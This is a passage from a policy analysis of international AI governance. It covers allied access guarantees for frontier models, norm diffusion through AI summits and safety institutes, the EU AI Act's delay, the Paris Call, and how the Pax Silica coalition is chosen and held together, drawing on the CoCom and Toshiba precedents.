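
Even a treaty, which sounds the most solid, would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again. Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Both required six months' notice, which may be the most valuable part of a treaty for an AI customer. Six months would give a bank time to move to another model, which customers did not have in June. But governments usually insist on an exception for national security. Commerce cited national security in June, so a treaty with a broad exception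 would not have stopped it. A useful treaty would at least require written reasons and evidence within a few days.

Licence exemptions are easier to grant, since an agency can do it by regulation, but they are also easier to lose. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule exempted trusted countries in its top tier, but the rule lasted only about four months. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the waivers for South Korean chipmakers' factories in China.

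An exemption that Congress writes into law should last longer, because a new administration can't simply repeal it. Australia and Britain have one for much American defence technology under AUKUS, their security pact with the United States, but officials keep a list of technologies it doesn't cover. They would want to put the newest model with dangerous hacking skills on such a list, so an exemption would probably protect access to ordinary models better than access to Mythos.

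Shared governance would give allies a say before a cut-off instead of a complaint afterwards, which is what Sharaf wanted. Agreeing on when a model is dangerous enough to withdraw would be a modest start. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that would score each technique on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
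- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first, since eight other models could do the same thing. Allied governments could adopt the scale and agree not to cut one another off over anything that scores below a certain level. Such an agreement would not have prevented the June order, but it would have made the order much harder to defend.

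The leading state can expel even a full partner from a joint programme. Turkey helped to pay for the F-35 fighter and its companies made more than 900 of the parts, but the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 after it bought Russian air-defence missiles. American officials considered the purchase a threat to the aircraft's secrets, and accepted the expense of finding new suppliers. Allies whose contributions are harder to replace, such as the Netherlands with its lithography machines, have more reason to feel safe.

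Hosted compute means running the model in the ally's own country. How well this protects the ally from losing access depends almost entirely on who controls the servers. If an American company runs them, Washington can order it to switch the model off, whether the data centre is in Frankfurt or Virginia. If an allied government holds a copy of the weights on its own machines, nobody can switch the model off remotely. American law might still apply, as the reference to "in-country transfer" in Lutnick's letter implies, but Washington would have to enforce it against a friendly government instead of ordering a company to comply.

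Britain has a comparable arrangement for nuclear weapons. Its submarines carry American-made Trident missiles. The prime minister can order their launch without American permission, but the missiles go back to the United States for maintenance. Britain could therefore act alone for some time after a quarrel, but not indefinitely. A copy of an AI model would also lose its value gradually. If Chinese developers stay four to eight months behind the American frontier and keep releasing their weights, anyone could download a model about as good within roughly that time.

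It would be hard to persuade the United States to hand over the weights at all, because every additional copy would increase the risk of spying that Belfield described. It would be most willing to share older models, which allies need least. It would probably trust only a few governments with very good security to hold the newest ones, and most of today's Pax Silica members would have to rely on a promise of access.

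## How a leading state sets norms

Both American-led positions include influence over norms, the shared expectations about how states and developers should behave, among the benefits of leading. American developers have led in AI models since before the first AI summit in 2023, but the US government's aims have changed since then, from safety testing to light regulation and recently to a mix of the two. Comparing the summits therefore gives a fair idea of how much influence comes from the lead itself.

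### Five ways to spread a norm

Political scientists usually begin with persuasion and imitation. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have, others copy them to look legitimate or to belong, even if nobody at home is asking for the change. Finally, people stop arguing about it. Votes for women took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some 48 more in the next twenty years. Copying rarely takes off before a third of all states, which today would be about 65, have adopted the norm. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. If governments were imitating a leader on AI, they would adopt a rule without a domestic campaign or a material reward, and keep it after the leader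 had lost interest.

A large market can spread a rule without persuading anyone. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how the European Union does this in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Her interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) gives five conditions. The market must be too big for companies to abandon, and the government needs capable regulators and the will to write strict rules. The rules must cover something that can't move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it easier to sell one version everywhere than to make a special one for the strict market. Companies then follow the strict rule worldwide, and foreign governments may copy it into their own law. A developer changing its model for customers outside the EU because of EU law would be evidence of this effect.

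Technical standards set norms less visibly. A testing body decides what to measure and publishes a method, and developers use it because customers or regulators already accept the results. Over time, the test comes to define what counts as dangerous. If standards spread this way, we would expect regulators to adopt tests or thresholds that nobody obliges them to use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but California used the same threshold in a 2025 law. China is also competing to set these standards. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

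A leading state can also accept a limit before asking others to. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which made it easier to negotiate the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Judging whether restraint has worked therefore requires looking at what a rival does after signing, as well as whether it signs.

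Finally, a leader can put conditions on access to something others need. The Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies under American pressure, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Conditions can change behaviour quickly, but people may comply only for the reward, without sharing the norm. Whether they return to their old behaviour when the reward disappears shows if they share it.

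### Four summits

| Summit and hosts | Main agreement | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 (Britain) | 28 countries and the EU recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | No participating government | Safety institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 (South Korea and Britain) | Ten countries and the EU agree to link their institutes, and 16 companies promise safety frameworks | China, from the governments' texts | A network of institutes, and frameworks from about a dozen companies |
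| Paris, February 2025 (France, with India) | About 60 signatories support inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (India) | 89 countries and the EU support wider access and trustworthy AI | No major AI power | Voluntary projects |

Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration at Bletchley Park, though its own position in AI was much weaker than theirs. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The United States, as the leading state, contributed mainly by being home to most of the companies. About a year later, British and American officials jointly tested one new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

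The Seoul summit produced the most specific promise of the series. The companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, counted 12 companies that had published such a policy. That is a decent result for a voluntary promise, and the deadline let outsiders check whether companies had kept it.

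US Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, criticised European rules on American technology companies, and advised governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement, although China signed it. Britain also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity and didn't do enough on national security.

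Vance was promoting a norm of his own, and governments moved towards it. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability law the same week, and 35 countries and regions signed the American statement on AI opportunity in June 2026. But much of this would probably have happened anyway. France had planned a summit about investment and public benefit before Trump took office. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council paper (Scott and Pan, 2026), attributes the wider retreat from regulation to governments' hopes that AI will revive sluggish economies.

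The New Delhi declaration shows that many signatures can mean little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) later gave 89 countries and the EU. This is well over a third of the world's states and includes both superpowers. Yet the signatories made no concrete commitments, so nobody can tell whether they are keeping to the declaration. It is neither clear nor specific, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms with these qualities are thought more likely to be effective.

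*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies in New Delhi voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages and cultures. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage studies in 2025, so the first promise partly described what they were already doing. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that the official outcome included neither. Speaking for the White House, Kratsios again rejected central oversight and urged countries to build their own AI on American technology.

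### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and began joint tests.

Both founding countries then changed their institutes' purpose. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included assessing foreign models and defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for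 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Testing survived all this better than its original purpose did. CAISI kept its agreements with developers and later added more. The agreements may have survived a change of president because early access to a model is useful both to officials who care only about hackers and to those who worry about loss of control.

In the twenty middle-power jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost no evaluation body has the power to act on what it finds. Governments widely accept that someone should examine frontier models, but most have not accepted that a bad result should stop a model. Scott and Pan recommend that the United States and Britain at least share their results with other countries and admit more members to the network.

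### Military AI

The United States tried to lead more directly on military AI. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department published a political declaration on responsible military use. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia were not among them.

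In a separate series of summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, fewer countries signed on when Washington withdrew. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action in The Hague. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The three texts differ, so the American absence may not explain the whole drop. Still, the pattern suggests that many governments had been following Washington and were not yet committed to the norm themselves.

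Restraint has a better record on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and American officials then publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Xi affirmed the principle in Lima two years later, though Russia has not followed. Xi's statement is the clearest case of a rival accepting a limit after the leading state had accepted it, but this limit was easy to accept because no government was known to want a computer to start a nuclear war, and nobody can check compliance.

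Washington may not keep its wider policy stable long enough for others to copy. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, began the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

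Published answers let customers and journalists compare developers, and could embarrass a company that leaves a question blank. This would count as a working norm only if laggards improved their practices to match the others. One early round of reports can't show whether that has happened, so the evidence would have to come from later ones.

The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Évian a month later didn't mention it, according to Tanner and colleagues. An organisation with its own staff can keep such a process going while leaders ignore it, but it has more trouble making anyone care about the results.

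### The EU's AI Act and its postponement

The EU did not have the best models, but its governments still hoped that the AI Act would set norms elsewhere. The Council of the EU announced in 2024 that the law "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

The Act meets Bradford's conditions unevenly. Europe's market is large and its consumers can't easily move, but it is less certain that companies will sell one version worldwide. Schwab and colleagues review arguments on both sides. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the EU's risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers. Data protection was different, because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored people's data and had no reason to keep a worse version for everyone else. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of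 practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

The second argument seems stronger for frontier models, since a developer that trains a model to refuse help with bioweapons has little reason to train another that doesn't. This also makes the EU's influence hard to prove, because the developer might have trained its model this way without the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

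Foreign governments have copied the Act's vocabulary more than its binding requirements. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Okolo and Raji (2026) explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the African Union's strategy uses some language similar to the Act's, but adds environmental damage and harm to African values as categories of risk. They also cite critics who think European rules fit poorly in countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them.

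The EU then delayed parts of its own AI law. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026). The separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter most at the frontier, stayed in force. Even so, a legislature in Brazil or Kenya considering a similar law has less reason to hurry when the EU's law isn't fully in effect.

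*The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, attributes the delay to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. Lutnick told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms, as CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports. But the idea of a delay also had supporters in member states and within the Commission, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*. Any effect Washington had came at least partly from its metal tariffs, and a country with a large market but no AI companies could have made the same threat.

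### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron tried to revive international AI safety commitments without waiting for the United States. Around 50 leaders, executives and experts joined a meeting at the Élysée Palace, many by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

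The first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but listed only nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists.

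| What the signatories promise | What is missing |
|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A date, and anyone responsible for writing it |
| Publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format | A date, and a rule on what counts as sensitive |
| Developers' support for independent evaluation | A firm duty, since it applies only "where appropriate" |
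| Ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | A level of danger at which developers must use them |
| Sharing of information on serious incidents | A reporting deadline, and agreement on whether to create a new mechanism |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | A date |

The promise on shutdown is the most useful, because it covers models that companies haven't released, which most earlier rules overlook. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this is weaker than it sounds because the US government hasn't set binding standards for frontier models. The French safety group CeSIA's main complaint, reported by Stanciuc, was that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

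Nine states are far fewer than a third of the world's countries, but which states are missing may matter more than how many have joined. The landmine ban spread in 1997 even though the United States refused to join, because each army that gave up its mines made some places safer. Frontier AI, by contrast, is concentrated in two countries, both of them critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. The Call partly gets around this problem by having companies sign for themselves. Two of the leading American developers have made promises that their own government declined to make, but Google has not signed, which leaves a large gap.

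Narrower norms attract more support. At the Paris Peace Forum that week, dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). This fits an argument cited by Finnemore and Sikkink that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. The chain from a training run to a loss of control is long and partly hypothetical. In September, leaders from over twenty countries did call for stronger human control of the most advanced models, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France hadn't signed.

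The Paris Call names that September appeal, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. It does not mention France's own 2025 summit or the one in New Delhi.

### Companies and California

Some observers think this diplomacy mostly follows what companies and American states have already done. The history of safety frameworks supports this view. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, setting out which precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions, and the Seoul summit turned the practice into a shared promise. No summit had imposed a binding requirement on developers by the time California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

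More than 28 American states had passed an AI-related law by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all. California matters most because so many frontier developers are based there. Its rules could spread in the way Bradford describes, since a company that has written a safety framework to comply with California law can publish it for everyone at no extra cost. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which suggests he takes their influence seriously.

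Company practice also shapes what governments think is reasonable. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all want outside testing, so companies would struggle to convince a minister who asks for it that it would destroy the industry. Okolo and Raji see this influence as a problem because companies set de facto standards that most of the world had no part in choosing.

Company norms are weak because the company can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. A law like SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, but mostly leaves the company to decide what the framework requires. Diplomacy probably matters less for inventing these practices than for spreading them to places California can't regulate. Zhipu, for instance, joined the Seoul commitments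 although no American law could have required it to.

### What the lead has bought

American developers were ahead at all four summits, so their lead can't explain why one administration helped to spread testing in 2023 and the next opposed new safety rules in 2025. The lead gives the United States something close to a veto over rules for frontier models, but less power to make others adopt its preferences. When other governments have moved towards the American position, tariffs, trade and their own wish for growth explain at least as much as the quality of American models.

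Being ahead has helped the United States most with testing, because foreign governments want to examine American models and need American companies' cooperation. This influence would shrink if the best models came from elsewhere. It also depends on the US government letting foreign testers examine the models, which it did less reliably in 2026.

A leader that changes its aims every few years can start norms but seems to have trouble sustaining them. Others maintained the parts of the 2023 agenda that survived. California kept the compute threshold, the OECD kept the Hiroshima questionnaire, and companies kept publishing frameworks. No one else maintained the military norms, and support for them fell when the United States left. Scott and Pan advise the United States to talk less about its superiority and more about its reliability, and the same advice applies to rules. If Congress passed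 one of the pending frontier AI bills, allies could more confidently base their own laws on that bill's tests.

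## Who belongs to the coalition and what holds it together

A coalition can choose its members by how they govern themselves or by what they supply. Amodei would start with democracies and admit other countries once they accepted the coalition's standards. The Trump administration looks for countries that can provide minerals, machines, money or customers, and asks little about their politics. Most of the likely members would meet both criteria, so the choice matters mainly in a few awkward cases, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Taiwan.

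### Sorting the June signatories

Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free according to their political rights and civil liberties. The table gives Freedom House's 2025 ratings for the countries that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by the end of June 2026, as listed in Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica*. It sorts the countries by their most obvious contribution, though several make more than one.

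| Main contribution | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, chip design and chipmaking tools | Costa Rica, Germany, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore | |
| Minerals | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Norway | Philippines | Kazakhstan |
| Energy and capital | | | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Telecoms networks | Finland, Sweden | | |
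| Shipping | Greece, Panama | | |
| Engineers and a large market | | India | |

These 22 countries and the European Union make 23 signatories, but Helberg announced 24 in IANS's *AI security* (2026). Italy, also rated Free, joined on 31 July.

Sixteen of the 22 countries are Free, so Pax Silica is mostly a group of democracies. That is weak evidence of how Washington chose them, because democracies also make most of the world's chips and chipmaking tools. The other six are better evidence, because a coalition that required democracy would have turned some of them away or asked them to change first, and Pax Silica did neither. Governments and news reports usually describe new members by what they bring. Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026) ("Argentina joins Pax Silica") presents Argentina as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, and the American announcement in The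 Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) gives Norway a leading role in minerals.

The ten governments that signed the more specific San Francisco Declaration in November are less democratic as a group, with only six rated Free. The photograph caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Qatar and the Emirates among the ten, but no EU member. The ten are the seven original signatories of Pax Silica plus the three that joined in January and February, so early membership explains who signed much better than politics does.

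### Three awkward cases

The Emirates would qualify for membership based on contribution, but not if elections were required. Amodei's condition for entry is about repression, and Reuters reported in 2019 that the Emirates had hired former American intelligence staff, who helped to hack the phones of activists and journalists. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* describes the country's aim as a "trusted and inclusive" AI ecosystem, but nobody asked the Emirates to show that it had stopped this kind of surveillance.

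Elections aren't a reliable guide to how a government behaves either. In 2022 researchers found Predator spyware on a Greek journalist's phone, though the Greek government denied using it. A coalition that took Amodei's condition seriously would have to investigate its democratic members too, and some of them would resent it.

Whether India qualifies as a democracy depends on which index the coalition uses. Freedom House calls it Partly Free, the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy, and the Swedish research institute V-Dem classified it in 2025 as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds elections without enough freedom to make them fair. No American government is likely to exclude India because of V-Dem's rating. Members would more likely decide they wanted India and then choose a definition that let it in.

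Taiwan easily passes both tests, since it is Free and makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, but it is not a formal signatory. Start Magazine reports that Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement. The obvious explanation is that most members don't recognise Taiwan as a state and would rather not provoke Beijing over a signature. Canada, which has both minerals and free elections, is also still outside the coalition, as is Mexico. So contribution explains membership better than values do, but neither explains every absence.

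### How a club holds together

Economists use the word club for a group whose members share something they can withhold from outsiders. James Buchanan set out the idea in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), with examples such as a swimming pool, where a fence keeps out people who haven't paid. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some people read Pax Silica as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. But a coalition against China couldn't withhold much of what it would produce from outsiders. For example, if export controls slow the Chinese military's use of AI, Chile is safer whether or not it helped.

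Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country values a slower Chinese programme at 4, would lose 5 in trade with China by joining the controls, and would gain 3 in benefits reserved for members. If the others can maintain the controls without it, the country gets 4 by staying out and 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 by joining, so it stays out and free-rides on their efforts. To persuade it to join, the coalition has to offer exclusive benefits worth more than 5.

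The calculation is different for a country that the controls depend on. If the Netherlands kept selling its best lithography machines to China, there would be no slowdown for it to benefit from, so it would get 0 outside the coalition and 2 inside. A coalition can therefore expect more from a few essential suppliers than from the many smaller countries whose participation changes little.

A member gets the most, 4 + 3 = 7, if it signs, takes the benefits and keeps its Chinese trade without being caught. A club therefore needs a way to catch cheats and a penalty larger than their gain.

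Pax Silica offers its members only weak exclusive benefits. They get investment opportunities, a planned fast lane for cargo through Panama, and a manufacturing curriculum from Stanford University called Foundry School. Funding for the Panama project is unclear. The State Department described up to $50 million of support, but the public funding notice listed the programme's estimated total as $0. Bureaucracy Times says this discrepancy doesn't prove the money was missing.

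Members most want access to American chips, which Washington grants through export licences, not through Pax Silica. Membership may help a licence application, but the declaration does not guarantee that it will. Joining can also provoke opposition at home. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

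### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. By its last years it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and all of NATO except Iceland. Like Pax Silica, CoCom had no treaty, but it did have 
a small staff in Paris, detailed lists of controlled goods, and a rule that every member had to agree before one of them could sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, all of which Pax Silica lacks.

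CoCom included dictatorships as well as democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship until 1974 and Greece was under military rule from 1967 to 1974, but both remained members throughout. Members cooperated because they feared the Soviet Union and depended on American protection. A 1951 law also let the United States cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents usually made exceptions.

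CoCom's controls lasted more than 40 years, which is an achievement for an informal arrangement. Soviet computers and microelectronics stayed years behind Western ones, and Moscow ran a large spying operation to get what it couldn't buy. It is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused, since central planning was bad at producing good computers anyway. Members argued constantly over the control lists. Britain broke with the stricter controls on China in 1957, and by the late 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

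The best-known breach involved companies from two close American allies. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler model. CoCom found out only because an employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to the committee in Paris in 1985.

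Japanese courts gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, which was too little to deter anyone. The American response hurt more. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. Japan also toughened its export law. Analysts still disagree about the military damage, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

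CoCom could detect very little by itself. It relied on each government to police its own exporters, and on the size of the American market to punish those who cheated. An AI coalition would have an even harder job, because a Chinese company can use a chip remotely without anyone shipping it. The affair also counts against the idea that shared values prevent defection, since Japan and Norway were stable democracies and neither government noticed what its companies were doing.

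After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members no longer had a reason to put up with its costs, and they closed it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gained many more members, including Russia, by giving up the veto that had made CoCom effective and letting each government decide what to export.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The closest equivalent to CoCom today is the cooperation between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on restricting exports of chipmaking machines. Since 2019, the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. In January 2023, three months after the United States imposed broad controls, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to tighten theirs. Japan began restricting 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began restricting some of ASML's older machines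 in September.

This cooperation was costly for both countries. ASML could sell less of its best-known equipment in one of its largest markets. Three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Beijing didn't call this retaliation, but the timing suggested it was.

The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to the controls for roughly the reasons in the numerical example. The controls would have failed without their companies, and the United States could also extend its own law to foreign machines containing American technology. When it did so for more equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had controls of their own. The exemption was a club benefit, since a company in an exempt country deals with its own government instead of the American one.

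The slow negotiations did let Chinese buyers stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even so, three governments restricting one type of product have done more to limit China's chipmaking than the much larger Pax Silica has, and they did it before Pax Silica existed. A wider coalition may be useful for minerals and markets, but it doesn't seem necessary for the tightest controls.

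### How the EU and India joined on their own terms

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the Commission had signed on behalf of the EU. It presented the signing as a contribution to European "tech sovereignty" and pointed to the Commission's recent package of sovereignty laws, including a second Chips Act. This fits awkwardly with Helberg's view. He promotes "innovation sovereignty" and has said that digital sovereignty risks "synchronized mediocrity", according to Start Magazine.

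Both sides could sign because the declaration is about supply chains and sets no requirements for European regulation. The EU kept its AI Act, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began five weeks later. The separate AI Opportunity statement, which favours light regulation, would have been much harder to reconcile with the Act.

Italy's government also calls its signature complementary to the EU's, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica Declaration*, and it is bidding to host one of the EU's gigafactories. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026) says that joining confirms the importance of the transatlantic partnership. Italy apparently sees no conflict between building with Europe and signing with Washington, and nothing in the declaration suggests one.

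India signed the declaration in February 2026 at its own AI summit in New Delhi, which let the government present the decision as part of its plans for AI instead of as a move against China. India's Economic Survey stresses the declaration's promise of economic growth at every level of the AI supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is a fair reading, noting that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once.

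India has gone further than most members by also signing in San Francisco and staying out of WAICO, but it remains in the BRICS group with China and Russia. Its government can say at home that it joined for investment and technology, and tell Washington that it is a trusted partner. So far nobody has made it choose between them.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June, and three weeks later the country signed the agreement founding WAICO. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference, spoke second and opened in Mandarin. He told the audience that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

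RUSI explains why Kazakhstan wants both the United States and China as partners. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI can become an export industry too. It needs foreign technology for that, most of all from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. The American developer Firebird plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. China also supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack, and it is a neighbour that Kazakhstan can't risk offending.

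On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity statement. According to the version of the story published by TechCentral, the letter says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It calls signing the declaration a commitment and urges governments to "choose deliberately". The letter does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

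The tone is very different from June, when Helberg told IANS that Pax Silica was "very flexible" and a "two-way street". The list of recipients is also strange, because some had signed only the AI Opportunity statement. The letter would warn them off WAICO without giving them even the modest benefits of Pax Silica.

There is no public sign that Washington sent the letter. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described the United States as only "signaling" that dual membership might be impossible. On 22 October, RUSI counted Kazakhstan as the one Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO. In November, the headline *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) presented the two memberships as an asset. Kazakhstan also kept working with Firebird and signed an initial agreement for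 a data centre on 2 October. No member is known to have left either group because of the leak.

### Ryan's objection

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, objects to dividing countries into members and outsiders at all. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), he supports Amodei's call for compulsory testing but thinks the international half of the plan is too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. Like supporters of a US-China agreement, he points out that the worst of these dangers wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders.

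Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, which a closed group will struggle to provide. Verification requires access to the places where the danger is, including countries the members distrust. Legitimacy matters because governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyberdefences and hospitals that couldn't cope with a new epidemic. He thinks democracies also damage their own claim to write the rules when they shut others out.

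Ryan's model is the nuclear age, which produced alliances but also institutions that included rivals, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wants a UN process on verification, with a central role for the most exposed countries in setting standards, and a body with wide membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification is hard, but takes this as a reason to start early. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft.

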